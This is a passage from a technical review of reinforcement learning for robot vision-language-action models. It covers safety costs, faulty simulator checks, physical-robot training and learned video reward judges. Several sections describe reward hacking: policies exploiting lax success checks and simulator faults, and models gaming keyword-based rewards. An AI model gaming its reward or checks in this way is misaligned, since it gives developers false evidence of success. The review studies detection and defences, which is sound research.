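where $\ell$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Taking the minimum means that a long safe stretch cannot compensate for one bad moment. Where the network predicts that the robot can stay safe, training follows the task reward alone. Elsewhere it ignores the task and steers the policy back towards safety. Across five simulated and robotic environments, Tayal and Nambi report 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA on average and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

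This method uses a learned safety estimate instead of a written rule. A vision-language model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and the researchers calibrate the scores with one safe-or-unsafe label per attempt. The estimate therefore has the weaknesses of any learned judge.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) points out that simulators almost always register a cost only after a collision has begun, which is too late for fast-moving machines. A written cost rule also can't count harm to anything missing from the simulation. In a simulated kitchen without people, an agent incurs no cost for swinging an arm through the place where a person would stand. *VLSA* (2025) therefore argues for a separate layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot operates, whatever the policy learned in training. This layer can protect only against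 dangers that someone has specified and the robot can detect.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to repair the check. Song and colleagues made their checks measure whether the gripper exerts force on the object, instead of reading the command sent to the gripper. They added conditions the instructions required, removed ones the instructions didn't mention, and counted a success only if it lasted one second. To make sure the new checks were not too strict, they confirmed that 1,233 scripted demonstrations still passed.

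A check that accepts every demonstration may still reject other valid solutions. Most of the errors in RoboDojo came from checks that were too strict, and repairing them raised one policy's success rate from 30.0% to 39.1%. Overly strict checks are especially harmful early in training, when rejecting a few rare successes can leave the policy with nothing to learn from.

Adding a condition to a check can also create a new loophole. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. When the reward depended only on the form of the response, a stronger model judged 42.6% of the smallest model's responses to be reward hacking. Matching keywords from a reference answer reduced this to 25.5%, but adding a keyword test for visual evidence, which a model can pass by mentioning an object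 without looking at it carefully, raised it to 27.7%. On ambiguous questions, the same addition raised it from 30.6% to 36.7%.

Randomizing properties such as friction and mass between attempts is meant to stop a policy from relying on simulator quirks that appear only at one exact setting. But it doesn't remove an error that occurs at every setting. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, the physics engine PhysX threw a can out of a basket from 91% of starting positions. Making the can ten times heavier, or having the engine calculate contacts more thoroughly, reduced the rate only to 90%, because the cause was a fixed threshold in the collision code.

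Correcting that threshold worked much better, raising LingBot-VA's successes on the five container tasks from 89 to 98 out of 100, with no ejections. A cruder fix, which limited how fast objects could separate throughout each attempt, lowered its success on one task from 90% to 50%. Changes to the physics therefore need testing as carefully as changes to the rule. Running the final policy in a different physics engine is another useful test. In MuJoCo, which LIBERO uses, the can flew out from only 5% of the same positions.

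A separate test that is not used in training can reveal reward hacking. If the training reward keeps rising while the score on the separate test stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the check. The separate test needs to measure success differently, not just use different code. If both tests read the gripper's command instead of its fingers, both will accept the mouse held above the stand. Developers who repeatedly choose policies by their score on the separate test are also partly training on it.

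A more accurate test can also provide some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues found that using the correct verifier at one training step in ten was enough to restore progress when a fault had only stalled it, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the habit the faulty verifier had rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A robot policy might similarly open the drawer properly but add a pointless tug.

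Another common defence is to penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) plans to keep its policy close to the pretrained one to limit the exploitation of errors in a learned simulator. Such a penalty discourages exploits that the starting policy almost never performs, but not ones it already performs by accident. In the drawer example, the starting policy tugs in 4.9% of attempts and opens the drawer in 2%. If training changes only how often each behaviour occurs, always tugging gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of −ln 0.049 ≈ 3.0, while always opening gives −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9. With a reward of 1 for either behaviour and a penalty coefficient of $\beta$ = 0.05, the training objective is 0.85 for tugging and 0.80 for opening, so the exploit still scores higher. For an exploit that the starting policy performs once in a million attempts, the divergence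 is 13.8 and the objective is only 0.31.

Reviewers can look for exploits before training starts by watching attempts that the check accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar audit for programming tasks. Sampling 16 answers per task was enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives. For robots, reviewers would need to repeat the audit during training, because the policy's behaviour changes and new exploits may appear.

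Random samples can miss rare exploits. If 1% of accepted attempts are false positives, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and reviewers need about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Automatic flags can direct reviewers to suspicious attempts, but when people checked flagged attempts for Zhou and colleagues, only 26% of the flags from RoboLab and 30% from RoboDojo marked real faults. Video alone may not be enough, since a false contact lasts a few milliseconds and falls between two frames. A video shows the can flying out of the basket, but reviewers need the simulator's record of forces and contacts to find out why.

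## Training on physical robots

A policy that trains on a real robot cannot exploit faults in simulated physics, because the drawer opens only if the arm really opens it. But physical training lacks most of the features that make automatic checks easy in simulation: an exact record of the drawer's position, resets on command, many attempts in parallel, and failures that break nothing.

### One arm against 2,048 simulated ones

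In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which one robot arm attempted tabletop tasks 456 times in six hours. That is 76 attempts an hour, or about 1,800 a day if the arm never stops.

Sun and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of a simulated scene on eight GPUs. Each copy made four attempts of up to 80 steps before the policy's first update, and collecting all 8,192 attempts took roughly 23 minutes. At that rate the simulator would produce about 513,000 attempts a day, some 280 times as many as the arm, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the tasks differ in length. At these rates, the roughly 150,000 attempts used to train SimpleVLA-RL on LIBERO-Long would take seven hours in the simulator and 82 days on the arm.

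Methods for real robots therefore try to learn more from each attempt. GRPO and PPO normally discard their rollouts after each round of updates. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method for real robot arms that keeps its rollouts. Its critic learns to predict the future reward of any action in any state, so old attempts stay useful after the policy changes. Half the data for each update comes from demonstrations and human corrections, and half from the robot's practice.

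The company Physical Intelligence reuses old data differently in *π*0.6*. The policy learns to imitate all recorded actions, good and bad, but its input also includes "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on how the critic rated the action. While the robot is operating, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive". *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also applies reinforcement learning to real robots, using a diffusion policy.

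### Finding out whether an attempt succeeded

The closest equivalent of a simulator's check is a sensor. A distance sensor at the back of the cabinet could measure how far the drawer is open, and a rule requiring 12 cm for one second would work almost unchanged. But someone has to mount, calibrate and test the sensor, and repeat the work for every other drawer. Some tasks need far more equipment, such as the motion capture system that earlier researchers used to teach a robot to flip an object in a pan.

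Fixtures and a careful definition of success can make it easier to reset a task between attempts. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a robot inserts a memory card into a computer. Success means pushing the card fully in without closing the lock, so the card comes out easily for the next attempt. A fixture holds the card when the robot needs to grasp it again.

A person can mark each attempt without sensors and can judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as how neatly a shirt is folded. For π*0.6, raters scored attempts on several qualities, and the company combined the scores into one success label. The labeling work grows with the number of attempts. Two rounds of training on box assembly took 1,920 attempts, which would take more than five hours to label at a hypothetical ten seconds each. Because the reward comes from people, this is reinforcement learning with outcome rewards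 but not, strictly speaking, RLVR.

A person can instead label some images and train a classifier to label the rest. Luo and colleagues steer the robot through a task and collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. They add more images if the classifier makes mistakes. The classifier then usually classifies more than 95% of test images correctly, but each new task needs its own images and classifier.

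A classifier with 95% accuracy may still accept many failed attempts. Suppose an attempt produces 100 images and counts as a success if the classifier accepts any of them. If the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of images, and its errors are independent, a failed attempt has a 63% chance of passing. In practice, errors on neighbouring images tend to occur together, which lowers this figure. But it also means that the policy may find positions that the classifier wrongly accepts for seconds at a time. Requiring several positive images in a row removes only the isolated errors.

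Such a classifier is a learned reward model for a single task. Fang and colleagues avoid training one by prompting a general-purpose vision-language model to compare images from before and after each attempt.

### What practice on real robots has achieved

The last three rows of this table come from Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a blog post in which the robot maker reports its own results.

| System and task | Practice | Main human input | Success rate |
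|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, assembly and other tasks, one or two arms | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, 6 for the longest | 20–30 demonstrations per task, classifier images, corrections, some resets | 100%, against 49.7% for imitation |
| *π*0.6*, folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots | 600 attempts | Demonstrations, success labels, resets | Over 90% |
| *π*0.6*, assembling boxes, two-armed robot | 1,920 attempts | The same, plus takeovers in 720 attempts | About 90% for folding and for labelling the box |
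| FIND, eight tabletop tasks, one arm | 6 hours in a typical run | 400 demonstrations, 30 scene recoveries | 55% before, 71.9% after |
| Humanoid, picking rings from a bin, two-armed robot | About 5 days | Demonstrations | 60% of grasps before, 67% after |
| Humanoid, handing over bottles, two-armed robot | About 3 days | Demonstrations | 80% before, 98% after |
| Humanoid, lifting warehouse totes, two-armed robot | About 4 days | Demonstrations | 77.6% before, 98.9% after |

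HIL-SERL gives the clearest comparison with imitation. On most tasks, Luo and colleagues trained an imitation policy with the same number of attempts and a similar number of human corrections. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the average success rate and cut the average time per attempt from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. The policy gets faster because later rewards count for less. If each step reduces a reward's value by 1%, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and one after 100 steps only 0.37. Imitation training does not reward a policy for moving faster than its demonstrator. Most of the perfect scores come from 100 trials per task, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

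Human corrections were essential for some of these tasks. Luo and colleagues compared training methods on three of them, and the robot never succeeded at any without demonstrations or corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded every time at flipping an object in a pan, 48% of the time at inserting the memory card, and never at assembling a car dashboard. With the usual 20 to 30 demonstrations plus corrections, it reached 100% on all three. The operator took over often at first and hardly at all by the end of training.

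A policy that starts out stronger may not need corrections. Physical Intelligence used none when it applied reinforcement learning to folding T-shirts and shorts. The first round of practice raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly increased speed. On the harder tasks of folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Physical Intelligence notes that corrections fix large mistakes, but that taking over disrupts the robot's work and doesn't teach finer qualities such as speed.

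Newer systems still depend on people. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a successor to HIL-SERL, starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises recent systems of this kind for using reinforcement learning to learn the entire task, including parts that may not need it.

Humanoid's results suggest this can be avoided. In its machine-feeding task, a robot picks steel rings out of a bin and puts them on a conveyor. The company applied reinforcement learning only to the picking, which was the hard part and had an automatic reward. By its own count, throughput for the whole task rose from 291 to 412 rings an hour, mostly because the robot moved faster. The company raised the speed in steps and let the policy recover its accuracy after each one. The original policy worked very badly when run at the final speed from the start.

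Training on one object also somewhat improved performance on others. The handover robot trained only with water bottles, yet it delivered 40% more snack cans per hour and 13% more small bags.

### Choosing the next task instead of resetting the scene

Resetting a scene can be harder than the task itself. To restore any mess to its starting arrangement, a robot would already need many of the skills it is supposed to learn.

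FIND, Fang and colleagues' system, avoids most resets by choosing tasks in reversible pairs. Opening the drawer leaves the scene ready for closing it, and hanging a mug on a stand leaves it ready for taking the mug off. After each attempt, the vision-language model looks at the table and picks out which of the eight tasks are now possible. The system then chooses among them at random, with a weight for each task of

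$$w = \max(\epsilon,\ 1-\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum that keeps every task in use. If the robot can either stack the cubes, which it manages 40% of the time, or open the drawer, which it manages 90% of the time, it will practise stacking six times as often.

The main VLA stays fixed while a small second network learns corrections to its movements. The robot uses a correction only when the critic predicts a sufficient benefit. Across five training runs, average success rose by about 17 percentage points. It rose much less when either the weighting or the critic's check was removed. People scored the test attempts, so the result does not depend on the model that supplied the rewards.

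That model matched human labels on all 100 image pairs in a separate test, although a test this size could miss an error rate of 2% or 3%.

The robot still needed help 30 times in six hours, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases it had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had wedged objects together, and in two an object had ended up out of reach. Its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so someone had to stay nearby. Fang and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach may not suit tasks that leave the robot nothing useful to do next. For example, a robot can't undo slicing a tomato the way it can close a drawer it has opened.

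### Damage and drift

To prevent damage during practice, Luo and colleagues use a low-level controller that limits how hard the arm can press in tasks involving contact. The company Humanoid also uses arms that give way when they hit something, but a joint can't give way any further once it reaches the end of its range, so the company measures the force at the wrist. If the force passes a threshold, the robot stops and runs its recent commands in reverse to pull the arm away.

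The stop also ends the attempt, so the policy loses the reward it might have earned. Humanoid reports that these stops became rarer during training. This is a simple way to include safety in an outcome reward, but it covers only forces that the wrist sensor detects, so an arm could still knock over a glass without triggering the stop.

Conditions also change during days of practice, which makes progress hard to measure. In one of Humanoid's runs, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the reward of the original policy, which the company had kept running in about a tenth of the attempts, rose just as much. The task had become easier, and training had achieved nothing. Comparing success rates before and after training would have missed this, so long training runs on hardware need a similar control.

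Humanoid aims for a 99.9% success rate and argues that more robot time alone will achieve this. Its evidence is that the learning curve on a real robot has so far followed the curve from a simulated version of the task, which eventually reaches 100%. This is an extrapolation, and the last improvements may be the hardest, because going from 98% to 99.9% means removing 19 of every 20 remaining failures. Confirming a 99.9% rate would also take about 3,000 consecutive successful attempts, or about 11 hours at Humanoid's reported rate of 279 totes an hour.

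### Practising in a simulator first

One way to save robot time is to train in an ordinary simulator and use the real robot only to test the finished policy. SimpleVLA-RL's transfer test showed that this can improve performance on real arms without making it reliable.

Matching a simulator to reality takes work for each gripper, object and type of contact. The company Humanoid gives this as a reason for doing its final training on hardware, although it develops its methods in simulation. Its software can also collect attempts from robots and simulators in the same run, but the company has not yet reported results from doing so.

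### Practising in a predicted world

A learned world model is a network that predicts what the cameras would show if the robot took a given action. It learns from recordings of robots, so nobody has to model each object's shape or friction by hand. Training starts from a real image of the scene. The policy chooses a few actions, the world model generates the next images, and the policy uses those images to choose its next actions. When the attempt ends, a second network classifies the generated video as a success or failure. GRPO can then compare several attempts without moving the robot.

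VLA-RFT (2025) is an early example whose title refers to "verified rewards in world simulators". But even a perfect rule can only check the predicted images. If the world model shows a drawer opening when the real gripper would have slipped, the rule will reward a failure. A world model that has mostly seen successful recordings may be especially prone to this error. Small errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the input for the next.

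*ReCal-VLA* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on LIBERO, with the simulator standing in for the real world. At one stage of training on LIBERO-Object, a policy that practised only in the world model appeared to succeed about 85% of the time, but its true success rate was 68.8%. Even if every real success was rewarded, about one reward in five would have gone to failed attempts.

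ReCal-VLA therefore mixes predicted attempts with real ones and regularly tests the world model. It takes the actions from recorded real attempts, runs them through the world model, and compares the predicted outcomes with the true ones. What matters for GRPO is whether the model ranks the attempts within a group correctly. If every predicted score in a group is too high by the same amount, the error cancels out. Chang and colleagues calculate two numbers from the true advantages $b$ and the predicted advantages $a$:

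$$\lambda = \frac{\sum ab}{\sum a^2},\qquad \kappa = \frac{\sum ab}{\sum b^2}.$$

The first, $\lambda$, sets how much a predicted attempt counts in training. The second, $\kappa$, sets how many real attempts to collect, and a lower value means collecting more. Suppose the test covers two groups of four attempts. In one group, a single attempt succeeds and the world model predicts this correctly. In the other, every attempt fails but the model predicts one success. Each group with one success contributes 4 to the sum of squares, so $\lambda$ = 4/8 = 0.5 and $\kappa$ = 4/4 = 1. Predicted attempts count for half as much because the model predicted a success that didn't happen.

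If the second group instead contains a real success that the model misses, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.5. The model's signals are then reliable but incomplete, so the system collects more real attempts to find what the model misses.

All the policies in the table below began with one demonstration per LIBERO task. The figure for WMPO, an earlier world-model method, comes from another project's test.

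| Practice | Average success | Simulator attempts for policy training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 0 |
| WMPO | 50.9% | – |
| World model only | 61.2% | 0 |
| ReCal-VLA | 68.8% | 21,800 |
| Simulator only | 67.7% | 38,400 |
| Simulator only, larger batches | 77.2% | 76,800 |

Mixing simulator attempts with predicted ones reduced the number of simulator attempts by 43% at about the same success rate. But the policy with the most simulator practice was still clearly the best, so predicted attempts are most useful where real ones are expensive.

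Chang and colleagues also tested this on a two-armed robot that folds T-shirts. The policy started at 58% success and reached 68% by practising only in the world model. It reached 86% with 160 real attempts and 84% with a mixture that included only 44 real attempts. Each rate comes from one training run and 50 test attempts, so the two-point gap is not meaningful, and even the gap between 68% and 84% could partly be luck. The saving in robot time is more certain, with a round of training taking about 40 minutes instead of 70.

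### When outcome rewards are practical on hardware

Training on a physical robot works best when the starting policy already succeeds fairly often, or when an operator can correct it until it does. Attempts should be short, failures harmless, and the scene easy to reset. The reward should rely on a signal that is easy to measure and hard for the policy to exploit. Opening a drawer meets most of these conditions, unlike carrying a full pan of hot oil, which meets almost none.

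Whether practice on a physical robot saves human work depends mainly on how much time a person spends on each attempt. If someone needs 15 seconds to reset the scene and mark the result, a thousand attempts take just over four hours of that person's time. In the same time, that person could record about 300 demonstrations at 50 seconds each, a duration within the range that PyRUA-DataFarm measured. For a simple task, those demonstrations might help just as much as the thousand attempts.

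The calculation changes if the robot scores its own attempts and needs help with only 6.6% of them, as in FIND. At a hypothetical 30 seconds per recovery, a thousand attempts require 33 minutes of human work. Someone still has to be available throughout, but one person spending half their time on recoveries could look after about a dozen robots.

The robot also has to do the task often enough to justify the training. A robot that lifts totes all day can quickly make up for four days of training. A household robot that opens one particular drawer twice a day would take more than seven months to make as many attempts as Fang and colleagues' arm made in six hours.

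## Learned reward models that judge from video

It is hard to write a rule for "tidy the table", because the rule would have to define which objects belong on the table and where the others should go, and both depend on the household. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in a simulator, it can be hard to express "the cloth is folded" as a rule about the positions of particles. For such tasks, developers give a vision-language model the instruction and a video of the attempt, and use the model's score as the reward. Unlike a classifier trained for a single task, one such model can score many tasks.

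### Four questions behind one score

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 of these methods and groups them by what their output indicates: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which attempt is better, or what will follow. A fifth group combines several of these.

Suppose a drawer counts as open at 12 cm. The robot has pulled it out to 10 cm, but it has rolled back to 2 cm. The gripper still holds the handle and there is time left. The correct answers at this moment are very different:

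| Question | Answer | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drawer open? | No | Rewarding a finished attempt |
| How far along is the task? | 2 of 12 cm, or 17% | Rewarding each step |
| Is this better than an attempt that never reached the handle? | Yes | Choosing which recordings to keep |
| How likely is success from here? | Perhaps 70%, if the policy usually recovers | Deciding whether to call for help |

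None of these answers can replace the others. A robot that stopped once its chance of success passed 60% would leave the drawer almost shut. A yes-or-no answer can't rank two failed attempts. A score learned from comparisons can, but in the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, adding 10 to the totals of both clips leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the comparisons alone don't show what score counts as success. The chance of success also depends on the policy, so the same image might mean 70% for a skilled policy and 5% for an unskilled one.

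### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade finished attempts from 1 to 5. An attempt gets 1 if nothing relevant to the goal has changed, 3 if it made good progress but missed a major requirement, and 5 if it met every requirement.

The choice of grades followed a comparison of rewards on three simulated tasks. Policies learned much more slowly from a model that predicted only success or failure than from one that predicted progress. Exact success labels from the simulator worked well, so the problem was in learning to predict them. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score and are easier for people to assign consistently.

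Most robot recordings show successes, so the team had to create failures. One method used language models to write new instructions for existing videos. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot was relabeled as a failed attempt at cleaning the pot, or a partly successful attempt at putting the pepper on a shelf. The other method cut successful videos short. GPT-5 mini then checked the grades and rejected doubtful examples.

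The resulting training set had 45,072 examples. Only 7,337 came from RoboArena, a collection of real policy attempts that people had scored from 0 to 100. For the 2,831 test examples, a person accepted or rejected each grade after watching the video, with GPT-5 mini's explanation of the grade on the screen.

The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, was off by 0.665 grades on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, GPT-5 by 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.906. The narrow lead over GPT-5 mini means little, especially since GPT-5 mini helped produce the labels. The average also doesn't distinguish frequent small mistakes from rare large ones. A model could score about 0.665 by being one grade off on two attempts in three, or by confusing complete failure with complete success on one attempt in six.

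The 1,000 RoboArena examples in the test are the most informative, because people gave the original scores and the failures happened naturally. Training reduced the larger model's error on these examples only from 0.847 to 0.768. Training on invented failures didn't help the smaller model here, as its error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without. They did reduce its error on the whole test from 1.450 to 0.845, which Lee and colleagues attribute to broader coverage of robots and scenes. But the rest of the test contains failures invented in the same way, so part of this gain may come from training on similar examples.

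The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the model had not seen, using different sources of reward. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward provided most of the benefit of a human judge without anyone watching the attempts. Gemini made basic mistakes on the drawer task that a distance sensor would have avoided. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to one in which the robot opened the drawer.

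### Robometer

Progress is easy to label in a demonstration, because a program can assume that it rises steadily from 0 to 1. A failed attempt has no such shortcut. The robot may pick up a pen, drop it and pick it up again, and someone would have to decide how much each moment is worth. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid this by also training their model on comparisons, which require only knowing which of two videos is better. A program makes the pairs in three ways:

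- It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and gives the instruction for one of them. The matching video wins, and the other gets zero progress throughout.
- It pairs part of a demonstration with a version in which some of the frames run backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter model that takes one or two videos. It estimates progress and success at every frame of the first video. Given a second video, it also predicts which of the two is better. In training, both videos have eight frames, so the model cannot use length to predict which is better. The training loss is the sum of the errors on the three outputs.

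The training set, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms, along with videos of people and simulated attempts. Nobody had to compare videos to build it, but people had already recorded the demonstrations, and some of the source datasets include human scores. The team sampled ten recordings from each source to find out how long operators kept recording after the task was done.

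To test the model, the team collected 976 new recordings with six types of body, including human hands. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.47 for the larger one. Without ties, a score of 0.64 would mean that the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly, and 0.50 would mean 75%. RoboReward has only five grades, so it produces more ties. These count as neither right nor wrong, which limits its score.

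The comparisons made the biggest difference. A version trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons that included no failed attempts raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

Robometer also worked better as a reward. On a real arm, a policy's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85% after about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer, compared with 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The reward models also decided when an attempt was over, so people only had to reset the scene. Each rate again comes from 20 trials. Robometer is more accurate and also gives feedback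 during the attempt, so the experiment doesn't show which advantage mattered more.

### RRM-Bench-1K

A common test of these models is whether their scores rise steadily over a successful video. On its new recordings, Robometer's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time. But a score based only on elapsed time, ignoring the video, would have a correlation of 1.00. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks. Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot met a condition of the task and when that condition stopped holding. They also labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task.

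The benchmark concentrates on four situations in which appearances mislead:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as sweeping a rag over a stain that remains.
- It handles the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place.
- It achieves something and then loses it.
- The decisive part of the scene is out of view.

The survey tested 27 evaluators, including 19 versions of specialised reward models and seven general vision-language models. The best were good at ranking whole attempts. When attempts at a task differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol and two other evaluators gave their highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time. Random choice would pick it less than half the time. For Robometer, RoboReward and GPT-6.1 Sol, full successes were about twice as common in the top-scoring tenth of attempts as in all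 attempts.

Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The last column of this table shows how often a model's score fell when the robot actually lost progress from one second to the next. The general models saw the whole video.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of final results ($\tau$) | Real setbacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
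| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |

RoboReward's figure is low partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes within a second. But the problem is general. On attempts with setbacks or an incomplete result, nearly two thirds of the evaluators mostly followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

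Detecting more setbacks usually meant more false alarms. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two images at a time instead of processing the whole video, it detected 36% of setbacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from about three quarters to a third.

Detection also depended on the type of setback. General models detected dropped objects fairly well but hardly responded when a robot put something in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success unless it is checked against the instruction. Robometer detected more than half of the cases in which a robot lost something it had already achieved, well above its overall detection rate.

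No evaluator could report that the view needed to judge the task was missing. About a third of the videos showed only part of the evidence, and nearly every evaluator was less accurate when the view was worse. When no camera showed the task, most evaluators that compared two images still reported progress. Extra cameras helped models that accept several views as separate inputs. An "unable to judge" output would also help, because the training program could then discard the attempt or request another view instead of rewarding a guess.

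Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the best models are good enough to choose between attempts or filter recordings. None is yet reliable enough to reward every step, which is the most demanding use because training reinforces whatever behavior the model overrates.

### Better judges and better instructions

General models used without adaptation tend to give scores that are too high. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated and real robots from scratch on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini models, and the scores often rose while the robots still failed. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model, also called SOLE-R1, writes out what has changed since the last observation and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100.

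Its training data includes many imperfect attempts. In simulation, the team inserted random movements into demonstrations and calculated true progress from distances, such as how far an object was from its goal. For real videos it reversed short segments and used each frame's place in the original recording as the label. After supervised training on 1.2 million written explanations of progress, along with general reasoning data, the team applied GRPO with a verifiable reward. A response earns up to 0.5 for its format and

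$$1.5\,e^{-|\hat p - p|/\tau}$$

for accuracy, where $\hat p$ is the predicted progress, $p$ is the label, and $\tau$ here sets how quickly the reward falls. With a hypothetical $\tau$ of 20, an estimate that is 10 points off earns 0.91 and one that is 40 points off earns 0.20. So RLVR trains the judge, and the judge then trains the robot. But for real videos the label is only a position in time, so this reward partly teaches the model to imitate a clock.

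Robots that started with random movements and learned only from SOLE-R1's scores reached at least 50% success on 24 unseen tasks. With scores from GPT-5, they did so on seven tasks, and with scores from the Gemini models, on five. SOLE-R1's remaining failures came mostly from scores that were too flat to learn from, sometimes because it missed brief events such as a latch releasing. Training it without the imperfect attempts made it much easier to fool. Newer general models may have narrowed the gap, at least in judging finished attempts. On RRM-Bench-1K, SOLE-R1 scored 0.20 for ranking final results, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.70.

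Demo2Reward, the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, leaves the model alone and improves the instruction. Vision-language models often report success too early, such as when a robot has picked up an object but not yet placed it. The method starts with a few demonstrations, usually three to ten, in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A program cuts them into clips that end at different moments. A second model looks at the first one's mistakes and rewrites the instruction, keeping a new wording only if it raises

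$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

Because the weight is small, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. An instruction that makes the model reject every clip therefore scores 1.00, while one that makes it accept every finished clip and reject 98% of the unfinished ones scores only 0.99. Once the search finds an instruction that rejects everything, it rarely moves away from it, so the researchers restart the search several times and keep the best result.

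Policies trained with the rewritten instructions outperformed those trained with other prompted models on a range of simulated tasks, and the method also worked on a real robot arm putting a lid on a pot. However, the unfinished clips come from successful demonstrations, so they can teach the model not to reward a robot too early, but they contain no examples of mistakes such as opening the wrong drawer.

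### Is a learned judge a verifier?

A learned judge scores videos automatically, and with fixed settings it can give the same video the same score every time. It still isn't a verifier, because no fixed rule links its score to a measured fact. If a drawer check wrongly passes an attempt that opened the drawer only 3 cm, an engineer can change the threshold, but a network that gives a closed drawer 5 out of 5 has no such threshold to correct, and retraining it may introduce new errors elsewhere.

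Narrower questions can bring a learned judge closer to a verifier. In *RoboStep*, a language model divides a task into steps and writes a progress formula for each. During training, a vision-language model only has to decide whether the current step is complete. The researchers trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks with different rewards:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Learned progress scores, five models | 4.4% to 11.8% |
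| Outcome only | 8.8% |
| Steps, with a vision-language model checking completion | 49.0% |
| Steps, with an exact rule checking completion | 58.8% |

The exact rule was better overall, but the vision-language model did better on cloth and similar materials (31.5% against 27.0%) and on liquids (51.9% against 39.5%), where rules are hardest to write. This is good evidence that a learned judge can fill a gap in an otherwise rule-based reward. The evidence against learned progress scores is weaker, because RoboStep's formulas also use exact positions from the simulator, while the five progress models received only images. SOLE-R1 did best of the five, at 11.8%, but this is far below what its own paper would suggest, so results with learned rewards evidently depend heavily on the tasks and the training algorithm.

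### How much annotation comes back

A general judge moves most of the labelling from each new task to a shared dataset. If each took 30 seconds, the 7,337 human scores in RoboReward's training set would represent about 61 hours of work. In that time, Luo and colleagues' five-minute procedure could supply images for more than 700 single-task classifiers. But RoboArena's evaluators had already produced the scores for another purpose, and anyone can use the released model without repeating the work. Robometer required no new comparisons, but Demo2Reward needs a few labelled demonstrations for each task.

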